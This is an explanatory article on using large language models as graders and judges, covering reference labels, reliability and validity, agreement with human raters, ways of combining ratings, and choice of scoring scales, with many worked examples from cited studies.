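# Using large language models as graders and judges: label sources, scores and agreement with human raters

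## What an LLM judge does and what it is checked against

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes replies to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. An LLM judge is an LLM used as a grader. It takes a task, one or more responses to that task and some instructions, and returns a verdict, which can be a mark, a yes or no, or a choice between two responses. The responses may come from another language model, a search engine or a student. The practice is already common. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites hundreds of documented commercial deployments, and *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) reports that university staff have begun to try language models for marking and feedback.

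In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) follow an earlier survey in describing what an LLM judge receives and produces. The judge receives the response, the criteria, the form of verdict wanted and sometimes a reference answer, which is a correct answer or model solution to compare the response with. It produces a verdict, often with an explanation and sometimes with suggestions for improving the response. If the criteria are a list of separate requirements, the list is called a rubric and each requirement a rubric item.

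Setting up an LLM judge takes little more than a prompt, and its verdicts usually look sensible. To check whether they are right, the designer needs a second set of verdicts on the same responses, called reference labels, and must be willing to treat them as correct. The judge is not given these labels, which usually come from human raters such as experts, teachers, professional assessors or crowd workers.

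### Four small examples

A mathematics problem has the answer key "(−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞)", and a model answers "all real numbers except -4". These are the same set, but a program that compares characters will mark the answer wrong. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* to explain why they used a language model as the judge. They prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the final answer in a long solution and decide whether it meant the same as the key. The reference labels were human experts' grades for the same solutions.

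Suppose a customer-service reply must be exactly 100 words long, must be friendly and polite, and must show empathy if the user is angry. *The Stability Trap* (2026) includes these requirements among its sample instructions and has a model turn such instructions into a yes/no checklist. A judge can then grade each item separately. The prompt in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) instructs the judge to give a 1 if the response fully meets the item and a 0 otherwise, to include a brief reason, and to ignore any weakness outside that item. A rude reply of exactly 100 words therefore passes the item on length and fails the item on tone. Not every item needs a judge, since an ordinary program can count words. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), code checks formatting and vocabulary, while GPT-4o-mini judges requirements that depend on meaning. Two human experts labeled requirements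 as met or not met for a sample of 250 responses.

The third example comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation of search systems under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which grades how well a passage serves a query. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, use a running example of a query from someone interested in sport's effect on society, athletes' pay, inclusion, business, equipment and more. The organisers split the query into nine subtopics. A passage gets 0 if it has nothing to do with the query, 1 if it is related but unspecific, 2 if it deals properly with one subtopic, 3 for two or three, and 4 for four or more. A passage about sport as a mirror of society's values gets a 2 because it covers only societal impact. An LLM judge can use the same definitions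 and return a single number, which the organisers can compare with a human assessor's grade.

The last example is an essay marked out of 100. Corsi and colleagues collected 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, where 70 or more earns a First and anything below 40 fails. In March 2026 they had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark all of them. The reference label for each assignment was the single moderated mark the university had awarded. If a judge gives 62 and the university gave 68, we can't tell from those two marks alone whether the judge erred or whether a second lecturer would also have given 62.

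From the first example to the last, the reference labels depend more on who assigns them. Two mathematicians will rarely disagree about whether a set of numbers matches the key, but essay markers can rank the same work in almost unrelated orders. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five markers graded 60 scripts of short physics essays, and the average correlation between two markers' rankings was 0.054, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. A judge's failure to match any one of those markers would be very little evidence about the judge's quality.

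### Reference answers and reference labels

A reference answer goes into the judge's prompt to help it grade, while the designer keeps a reference label out of the prompt and uses it afterwards to check the judge's grades. In the mathematics example, the interval is the reference answer and the expert's "correct" is the reference label. An essay judge may have no reference answer, but nobody can tell how well it grades without reference labels.

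Giving an LLM judge a reference answer can greatly reduce its errors. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the paper that gave the method its name, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced the failures to 6, and putting a separately produced solution in the prompt reduced them to 3. Solving first could still fail because GPT-4 could copy mistakes from the answer it was judging. In one case, it correctly answered 19 when asked only how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10, but when judging a wrong solution to the same question, it reproduced that solution line by line and arrived at 20.

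GPT-4 generated the solutions it used in this test, so a reference answer need not be written by a human or be correct. If the reference answer is wrong, the judge will consistently give faulty verdicts.

### One response or two

All four examples use pointwise judging, in which the judge grades one response by itself. In pairwise judging, it sees two responses to the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues note that pairwise comparison picks up small differences that a mark out of ten may miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Six systems make 15 pairs, and twenty make 190. Pointwise grading scales better, though they expected its scores to change more when someone replaces the judge model.

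Pointwise scores also convert into pairwise verdicts. Reward models, which developers use to train language models, score each response separately, and *JudgeBench* (2024) explains that the response with the higher score counts as the preferred one. Converting pairwise verdicts into scores is harder, because a verdict doesn't show whether either response is any good. In one of Zheng and colleagues' cases, two chatbots both got a small logic puzzle wrong, but GPT-4 called both right and chose the one with the clearer explanation. Such a verdict may be tolerable for choosing between two chatbots, but it would be useless for marking an exam.

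### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed, and valid if the verdict measures what it should. Following the social sciences, Chehbouni and colleagues link reliability to random error, which scatters the results of the same procedure, and validity to systematic error, which pushes them in one direction. Averaging many runs of a judge reduces random error but not systematic error.

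An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same input. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on pairs of chatbot conversations, with identical prompts and settings. The most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, returned the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

A steady judge is not necessarily valid, because it may keep its verdict even when it should change it. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with judges that had to decide whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the format, register or word order of a sentence. Others made it claim more, for instance by turning a method that may help in one river basin into one that helps in all basins. Three human annotators determined which edits should change the verdict. Seven judges, at settings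 that made them comparably steady, kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed it, but changed it on only 31.9% of those that should have. A test that measured only steadiness would therefore have passed them. The result covers only overclaiming, and judges may well notice more when the task is to match a number to an answer key.

A capable judge can also measure the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines a study of language models working in teams. The study was meant to count falsehoods that a model asserted, but its judge counted any incompatible statement, including a model's report that a teammate had made a mistake. Three capable judges made the same error under the original scoring method, so a better model would not have fixed it. The miscounting varied with the treatment under study, so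 it biased the comparison rather than just adding noise.

LLM judges are usually validated by measuring their agreement with human raters. This evidence is only as good as the human labels, and it assumes that the judge and the raters were asked the same question. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that tested judges on the "fluency" labels of SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. The human raters had used a scale from 1 to 5 and had seen five summaries together. One paper gave its judge a scale from 1 to 3 and its own definition of fluency, and another gave no definition. When the judge and the raters answer different questions, their agreement is hard to interpret, whether it is high or low.

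The literature uses terms loosely. For example, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses "reliability" for four properties, one of which is validity. Calling a judge "reliable" may therefore mean that it gives the same judgment when shown the same input again, that it agrees with people, or both.

### Where the method came from

Before 2023, the two main ways to compare chatbots were to pay people to read the answers, which was slow and expensive, or to compute a metric such as BLEU or ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with a human-written reference. Haldar and Hockenmaier note that such metrics do well on translation, where several reference translations exist, but badly on open-ended tasks. For example, two good blog posts about the same holiday may share very few phrases.

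Zheng and colleagues proposed using a strong language model in place of a human reader, and built MT-Bench to test how well this worked. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, the sciences, and the humanities and social sciences. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, ranging from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chat assistant, to GPT-4. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 also judged the pairs.

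GPT-4 agreed with a human vote 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with humans 87% of the time. These results are the source of the claim, still repeated, that LLM judges reach over 80% agreement with human preferences.

Those percentages exclude ties, including any pair on which GPT-4's verdict flipped when the two answers swapped places. Excluding ties cut the first-turn MT-Bench comparison from 1,343 votes to 859. With ties included, GPT-4 and humans agreed 66% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. With or without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, which was a striking result in 2023. The 85% figure measures agreement with human raters, not how often GPT-4's verdicts are correct.

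The agreement figure is a poor guide to other uses. The votes recorded which answer people liked, and GPT-4 matched them well but accepted most of the wrong mathematics it was given under the ordinary prompt. The six models also differed widely in quality, which made many of the comparisons easy. Agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart, and a team choosing between two versions of one product faces the harder, closely matched kind of comparison. Some of the agreement may not reflect quality. Chen and colleagues reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes with predictors that used only the surface form of the answers.

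Results from later judges do not justify using the figure as general evidence that LLM judges are reliable. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in spring 2026, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness. Agreement can also vary within a single task. On the essays from Corsi and colleagues, the best result was 0.62 at Cambridge but 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan University, with the same models and prompt design. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

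### The decisions, in order

Somebody who builds a judge, or who has to decide whether to trust one, faces roughly these choices.

1. What should the verdict mean? "Quality" is too vague. "The final answer equals the key" will do, and so will "the passage deals properly with at least one subtopic". It helps to write down as well what must not affect the verdict, such as length.
2. Who supplies the reference labels, and under what instructions? At least some responses need two or more independent raters, or nobody will know how far people agree on the task.
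3. What does the judge see, and what does it return? This covers pointwise or pairwise judging, the scale, one overall grade or separate rubric items, whether to supply a reference answer, and which items to leave to an ordinary program.
4. How will agreement with the human raters be measured, and which human-human figure will stand beside it? Norman and colleagues want the headline number to correct for chance, and want at least two test sets, one that records preferences and one that records correctness.
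5. Which faults will the designer look for? Three or more repeat runs and a swap of the order in pairwise judging are the minimum in their protocol. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) puts checks on the judge's own consistency before any comparison with people. There is a good practical case for that order, because repeat runs need no labels and can rule out a bad judge before anyone pays for human grading.
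6. What will the report contain? It should name the judge model, its date and its prompt, and show how the judge's known errors affect the conclusion. A new model, a new prompt or a new population of responses sends the designer back to step 4.

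## Choosing the source of the reference labels

Reference labels can come from one expert, several experts, crowd workers, marks an institution has already awarded, an answer key, or a language model, with or without human review. These sources differ in cost and in what they measure, and all of them contain errors.

### How errors in the labels distort the test

If a single rater marks responses as correct or incorrect and is right 85% of the time, a perfect judge will agree with the rater on only 85% of responses, because it disagrees wherever the rater errs. A judge that gives the same labels as the rater, mistakes included, will agree on 100%, so choosing the judge with the higher agreement would mean choosing the less accurate one.

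A judge can make many of the same mistakes as a rater without literally copying the rater, for example if both are too generous to long, confident answers. Training can produce this overlap. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inherit the raters' biases and inconsistencies.

On a two-way choice, the judge and the rater agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, a judge that is right 90% of the time would agree with a rater who is right 85% of the time on 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78% of responses. Two raters who are each right 85% of the time, also with independent errors, would agree on only 74.5%.

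Adding raters makes the reference labels more accurate if the raters' errors are independent. With three independent raters of this quality, all three are right 61.4% of the time and exactly two are right another 32.5%, so the majority is right about 94% of the time. Measured against that majority, the perfect judge rises to 94% and the judge that copies the first rater falls to 87%, so the better judge now scores higher. If all three raters learned the same wrong rule, they will make the same mistakes, and their majority will be no more accurate than one of them.

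### Human raters and existing marks

Using one expert is the cheapest way to get specialist labels, but the labels then reflect only one person's reading of the criteria. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), each of 330 machine-written answers got a single human label of correct, incomplete or incorrect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with 68.7% of the labels under strict matching and 83.9% when "correct" and "incomplete" were merged. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 54.2% and 84.4%. Claude's advantage therefore depends on the distinction between "correct" and "incomplete", and with one label per answer we can't measure how consistently people make that distinction.

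Reference labels can come from several experts, but this costs money. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists for *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, and paid each of them with a $75 gift card. The researchers wrote 25 instructions for each field, and the experts and the judge, GPT-4, chose the better of two responses to each instruction. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

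Those figures are too old to show what judges can do now, and even then they had two possible explanations. GPT-4 may have missed things a clinician would catch, or the clinicians may have differed among themselves. A newer comparison in finance, *ICBCBench* (2026), found 72.9% agreement between LLM judges and experts on pairwise choices, which is only slightly better than the earlier figures but higher than the experts' agreement with one another. The paper also credits the judges with "super-human scoring stability", but its sample of 15 items is weak evidence for that claim.

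Experts can agree closely when they share detailed criteria. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), graders marked financial work against a rubric, and their scores correlated at 0.986 with one another and at 0.965 with a lead expert's. Their disputes were over whether someone else could verify and maintain the financial models, and seldom over numbers. The rubric also raised the LLM judge's correlation with the expert grades from 0.204 to 0.627.

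Crowd workers cost less than specialists, so a designer can afford several per response. They are a sensible source for judging how an ordinary reader reacts, such as whether a reply seems rude, but a poor one for judging specialised correctness. Szymanski and colleagues argue that an average user may not notice an inaccuracy or see why a dietary restriction matters. Hiring more crowd workers doesn't fix this, because people who lack the same knowledge tend to miss the same error.

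Marks that an institution has already awarded take almost no effort to collect. They measure what the institution rewarded under its own rules, and a single final mark, like the university marks in the essay example, doesn't show whether markers disagreed. The institution's authority can still make its marks the right reference labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) compared an LLM's grading with human assessments on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, where an official committee of experienced members and judges examines candidates. The LLM's grading differed substantially from the human assessments. An LLM judge meant to replace that committee has to match its standards, even where another lawyer might defend a different mark.

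### Labels from known answers

If a question has a known correct answer, a designer can label responses without asking anyone for an opinion. *JudgeBench* uses this method to turn existing question sets into tests for judges. It takes hard questions that have answer keys, collects several responses to each, and checks them against the key. It discards any question whose responses are all right or all wrong. For each remaining question, it pairs a correct response with an incorrect one, and the correct one is the reference label.

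If a strong model wrote the correct response and a weak model wrote the incorrect one, a judge could pick the winner by its style, or the error might be too obvious to test the judge. The builders therefore wanted responses of similar ability and style. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes the result as 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with each judge seeing every pair in both orders. In the original 2024 tests, GPT-4o often did only slightly better than guessing, and reward models reached 59–64%.

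*CodeJudgeBench* (2025) uses 1,055 programming competition problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. It pairs a verified good response with a bad one for three tasks: writing code, repairing it and writing tests for it.

Labels from an answer key take little work to produce once the key exists, and a judge gets no credit for sharing human tastes. But they assess only what the key covers. A response can reach the right number through invalid reasoning, so proofs need expert graders. The key can also be wrong. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the GPT-4-written reference answers for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found 15 faulty. Some had the wrong final answer, and others had the right one with invalid reasoning.

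### When the judge cannot answer the question itself

Krumdick and colleagues asked whether a judge can recognise a correct answer to a question it would get wrong. Nine analysts at a financial services company helped build a set of 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers. Each question took about an hour to write, clean and verify. The researchers added 40 MT-Bench questions, with corrected references, and had six models answer all 200 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. Each response received three human labels, each of them "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure".

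Five of the six models then served as judges under three conditions: with no reference answer, with the judge's own answer as the reference, and with a human-written reference. Because the judges had also answered the questions themselves, the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table gives the results for GPT-4o in Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

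| GPT-4o as judge | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, questions it answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Pairwise, questions it got wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Pointwise, questions it answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Pointwise, questions it got wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o was a poor judge of questions it couldn't answer, and in the pairwise test, using its own wrong answer as the reference made it worse. A correct reference restored most of the agreement with human raters and mattered more than the size of the judge. On pairs from questions each model had got wrong, the small Qwen 2.5 7B with a human-written reference reached an agreement of 0.63, about twice that of GPT-4o without a reference.

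Krumdick and colleagues also tested GPT-4o's answers as references, using only those that people had confirmed were correct. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.61 with these references, 0.69 with human-written ones, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with references deliberately altered to be incorrect. They conclude that having someone check a model's answer is enough, which saves writing one from scratch, but that the check is necessary.

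The design probably makes the human-written references look better than they are. The raters saw these references and were told to grade as if they were correct. If a judge was given the same reference, a mistake in it would have misled both the judge and the raters and still counted as agreement. This is a small concern here because the analysts checked the references repeatedly, but it would be a serious one with unverified references.

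The judges in this study date from 2024, and current models can answer many questions that those judges could not. The problem remains for harder questions, wherever people use a judge to test models at the limit of the judge's own ability.

### Labels that models make

Models can draft labels for people to correct. In *Tiny Moves*, Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues (2026) had an LLM insert wrong entities, wrong relationships and irrelevant statements into descriptions of 20 biological pathways, and two domain experts reviewed and corrected the results. An LLM judge was then given the original statement, the corrupted one and a system's repair, and decided whether the error was still there. Planting errors is an efficient way to get labels because the designer knows where each error is, but errors an LLM invents may be unlike the ones real systems make.

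Another approach is to have the model label everything and people review the doubtful cases. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), which used an LLM to find communication and collaboration skills in job advertisements, recommends sending people the cases that the model flags as borderline or that look inconsistent. The model in that study sometimes misapplied detailed rules, such as the rule that a single mention of mentoring counts as communication only if the advertisement elaborates on it. A model can make such mistakes without any sign of doubt, so reviewers should also get a random sample of the confident cases. Reviewers who see the model's label first may be inclined to accept it.

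Labels produced by models alone cost the least, but testing a judge against them measures its agreement with another model. If the judge and the labeling model make the same errors, the test can't detect them. This circularity has become a particular concern in search evaluation.

Some projects use model-made labels because the planned human labeling is not completed. The Million Large Language Models track at TREC asked participants to predict which of more than a thousand simulated expert LLMs would answer a question best. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models Track* (Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that TREC's assessors wrote 50 test questions and were then supposed to label the answers from the top-ranked LLMs, but this plan was not fully carried out. Instead, the track obtained human-written answers to 37 of the questions, and GPT-5 scored every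 LLM's answer 0, 1 or 2 by comparing it with the human-written one.

Only 16 of the 37 questions got any relevant answers. Every LLM got the same score on the other 21, so those questions can't be used to distinguish good predictions from bad ones. The assessors had picked questions that three other models answered badly, so the LLMs may have failed on them too. GPT-5 may also have judged too strictly. Human labels on even a small sample of the answers would have helped distinguish between these explanations. The track did give the judge human-written answers to work from, and Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest that this was the most useful thing to keep.

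### Combining several raters

When several people label the same response, the designer needs a rule for combining their labels into one reference label. Different rules can produce different labels from the same ratings. For example, if two of three raters say that a response contains an error, a majority vote would mark it as containing an error, but a rule that requires unanimity would not.

| Rule | Resulting label | Main drawback |
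|---|---|---|
| Majority | Error | Loses the dissent |
| Average | 0.67 | Can hide a split |
| Strict consensus | No error | Misses many real errors |
| Full distribution | 67% error, 33% no error | Needs several ratings per response |

With only two categories, the average and the distribution contain the same information, but on a scale with more points they don't. Four ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5 average 3, as do four ratings of 3, but the first group is divided and the second is unanimous.

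Under strict consensus with two raters, an error counts only if both flag it. Suppose each rater independently catches 85% of real errors and wrongly flags 15% of good responses. Both will catch the same real error about 72% of the time and wrongly flag the same good response about 2% of the time. The rule suits cases where wrongly flagging a good response does serious harm, but it makes good judges appear to flag too many responses. If 20 responses contain real errors, a perfect judge flags all 20, but both raters agree on only about 14. The other six or so are counted as the judge's false alarms.

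Designers can also drop the responses on which raters disagree. Krumdick and colleagues took the majority of three labels and excluded the 14% of responses with no majority or a majority of "not sure". That is reasonable for a study of clear-cut correctness, but their kappas measure agreement only on the clearer cases, and a judge in use will also have to grade unclear ones.

Keeping the full distribution avoids that loss. The judge then has to produce a distribution too, for instance through repeated runs, and the designer compares the two. This approach needs several human labels per item. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), which trains judges to match the spread of human opinion, reports that most existing datasets have only one because human labeling is expensive.

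### Items with more than one defensible rating

Raters can disagree because one of them made a mistake. But even one careful rater may find two labels reasonable, because the instructions leave a term such as "toxic" vague or the item lacks context. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy. They distinguish two ways of asking for a rating: a forced choice, which requires one label, and a response set, which lets the rater select every label that could reasonably apply.

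Forced choices don't show whether a rater would also have accepted another label. Suppose half the raters call a comment toxic and half call it not toxic. Each rater might be sure of their answer, or they might all think that both labels are defensible and pick one at random. The forced choices are identical, but in the first case 50% of raters would accept "toxic" and in the second 100% would. A moderator who removes whatever most people could reasonably call toxic should remove the comment only in the second case. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the response sets (the labels each rater would accept) from forced choices unless the instructions tell raters how to choose when more than one label is defensible.

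Forced-choice labels affect the choice of judge because people and models may resolve doubt differently. Suppose a judge and a human rater both find a comment borderline, but the human defaults to "not toxic" and the judge to "toxic". If each must choose one label, they are recorded as disagreeing even though they see the comment the same way. Another judge may match the human's forced choices but accept a quite different set of labels.

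An earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports tests of eight commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. But when the models were judged by response sets, Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. The final version, which covers nine models, reports a largest loss of 31%.

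These losses are partly simulated. The existing datasets had only forced choices from people, so the researchers assumed a rate at which raters who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, and varied that rate. A real project's losses would depend on its raters. But the proof does not depend on the simulation, and the remedies require fairly few resources.

The simplest way to record that two labels are both reasonable is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it in those cases. If that isn't possible, raters can select all the labels that apply. If a project already has forced-choice ratings, researchers can collect both forced-choice and select-all ratings on a small subset. In the experiments, 100 items worked almost as well as complete information. With forced choices alone, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the distribution of human labels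 with the distribution of the judge's labels, instead of comparing single verdicts. Their framework covers separate categories and grades, but not continuous scores.

### When the human labels are weak

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, rated how comprehensive each step of the analysis was by comparing it with the Court's own reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro rated the same analyses.

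On comprehensiveness, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.09 among the students and 0.41 among the three judges. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement. The students' alpha was low even though 87% of their ratings were within one point of each other on the five-point scale. Raina and colleagues explain that nearly all the ratings were near the top of the scale, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement, leaving little beyond chance to raise alpha.

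Each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges were reliable but not valid. The evidence that they were not valid is weaker than it looks, because the students' average is itself noisy. If alpha is taken as a rough measure of one rater's reliability, the standard formula for averaging ratings gives a reliability of about 0.23 for three raters. Even a judge that measured comprehensiveness perfectly would then correlate with their average at only about 0.48. The judges' correlations were below that, but much closer to it than to 1. The labels were good enough for a coarser question, since students and judges ranked the three prompts under study in the same order.

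In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) used GPT-4o to judge whether a model had abandoned its position under philosophical argument, and checked the judge against human labels on 152 items. Two people labeled 30 of these. Their kappa on whether the model had given way was 0.395, while the judge's agreement with them on the same items was between 0.405 and 0.469. Au and Noronha attribute the low agreement to ambiguity near the boundary between holding a position and partly giving it up. That fits the pattern of disagreements, but labels this inconsistent can also make a judge's errors hard to detect. The better response is to rewrite the definition of partly giving way and label the items again.

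### A labeling procedure

Labeling should start with written guidelines that define every label, give borderline examples and state what to do when two labels seem to fit. Krumdick and colleagues told their raters to mark a response incorrect if its final answer matched the reference but its intermediate steps did not. Raters could consult outside sources but not LLM chatbots, and could report errors in the reference in a notes box.

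The next step is a pilot in which at least two people separately label the same few dozen responses. Their disagreements will show where the guidelines are unclear and need revising. The final test should exclude the pilot labels, since the raters made them before the guidelines were revised.

The main sample should include weak, middling and strong responses. *BizSage* (2026), a study of AI systems for business research, drew 100 outputs from seven systems and three kinds of task, and had five people with doctoral-level training score every one. If five raters are too expensive, two people can label a subset independently and one person can label the rest. The subset shouldn't be tiny, because the estimate of agreement would be imprecise. If two raters agree on 70% of 30 items, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, compared with about nine for 100 items.

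Raters should not see the judge's verdict or know which system wrote a response. The *BizSage* raters had no part in building the system, and they saw anonymous outputs in random order. The judge should also be final by this stage. *FinTradeBench* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, froze its judge and validated it against blinded human ratings. If the designer keeps adjusting the judge's prompt to fit the labels, agreement on those labels will overstate how well the judge does on new responses.

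When raters disagree, a third person should choose the label after seeing their reasons but not the judge's verdict. Researchers should keep the original labels, because agreement between humans has to be calculated from the ratings people gave before anyone reconciled them. Any recheck of the labels should include a random sample of the responses on which the judge and the labels agree, as well as those on which they disagree. Rechecking only the disagreements saves time, but it leaves in place every error the judge and the labels share, and each correction that matches the judge raises the judge's score.

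## Writing the judge's instructions and defining the score

The labeling guidelines make a good first draft of the judge's prompt, because the judge and the human raters have to answer the same question. Prompts differ widely in how much of the scoring they specify. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a sample prompt for rating the quality of a response from 0 to 100, in which the judge is instructed to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness and return only a number. The judge therefore has to decide how many points to deduct for a factual error. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) gave their judges the task, the response, a reference answer worth 5 points and a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5.

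### One response, two or a list

Pairwise judging picks up small differences between answers, but these may be irrelevant to quality. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of MT-Bench answers, recorded which one the judge preferred, and rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more flattering or more long-winded. The judges, four open Llama and Qwen models, switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when they scored each answer separately.

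Some of those switches may be justified, since a fuller answer to an open question can be better. A second test avoids this problem by using responses that a program had verified as following the same formatting instructions equally well, so the right verdict was a tie. Scoring the responses separately produced ties in 85–93% of cases, but the pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2–7%.

*SCAN* (2025) cites earlier work in which pairwise judging was more reliable, so neither format is always better. Pairwise judging suits a choice between two systems when they differ in overall quality. Pointwise judging is the natural choice when each response needs its own grade, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) makes this point about rubric marking and feedback to students.

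In listwise judging, the judge ranks several responses at once, which takes fewer calls than comparing every pair. Tripathi and colleagues warn that the order of two responses can then depend on which others are in the list. In pairwise judging, a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which gives no ranking.

### Choosing the scale

A yes/no verdict suits a requirement with a clear threshold, named categories suit differences in kind, and a numeric scale suits differences of degree. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, used all three on 100 chatbot conversations, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy (yes/no) and 81% on response length (categories). On four qualities rated on a scale, such as helpfulness, it matched only 38–58% of the time but was within one step in 85–93% of cases. The test had only one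 yes/no criterion, and a language model wrote both the conversations and the labels, so it is weak evidence that yes/no verdicts are more accurate in general. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, reports that yes/no criteria give the best agreement with experts, but that coarser labels discard information.

If the judge gives a number, the designer has to choose the range. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The study took 25 items from each of six benchmarks, which covered sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and MT-Bench's open questions. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study tested the range, not the number of available grades.

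Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares the differences between items with the differences between raters on the same item. The calculation starts from a table of n items and k raters and splits the variation into three mean squares: I for differences between items, R for differences between the raters' average scores, and E for whatever is left. For a single rater,

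ICC = (I − E) / (I + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(R − E)).

An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 1 means identical scores. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the ICC falls when one rater is consistently more generous. Suppose people give five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the ICC is 0.83. If the judge scores every answer two points higher than people do, the ICC drops to 0.56.

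The table compares the average human score for each item with the average LLM score.

| Scale | Human–LLM ICC | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0–5 scale performed best overall, but its lead over 0–100 is small and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The best scale also varied by benchmark. Sentence similarity favored 0–100 and MT-Bench favored 0–10, though each benchmark had only 25 items. The task mattered far more than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC was 0.905 for sentence similarity and 0.517 for MT-Bench.

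An ICC also depends on how much the items differ from one another. The same gap between raters lowers it more when the items are close in quality. On the 0–5 scale, the average gap between people and LLMs was almost the same for summaries (10.0%) as for sentence similarity (10.2%), but the ICC for summaries was only 0.582.

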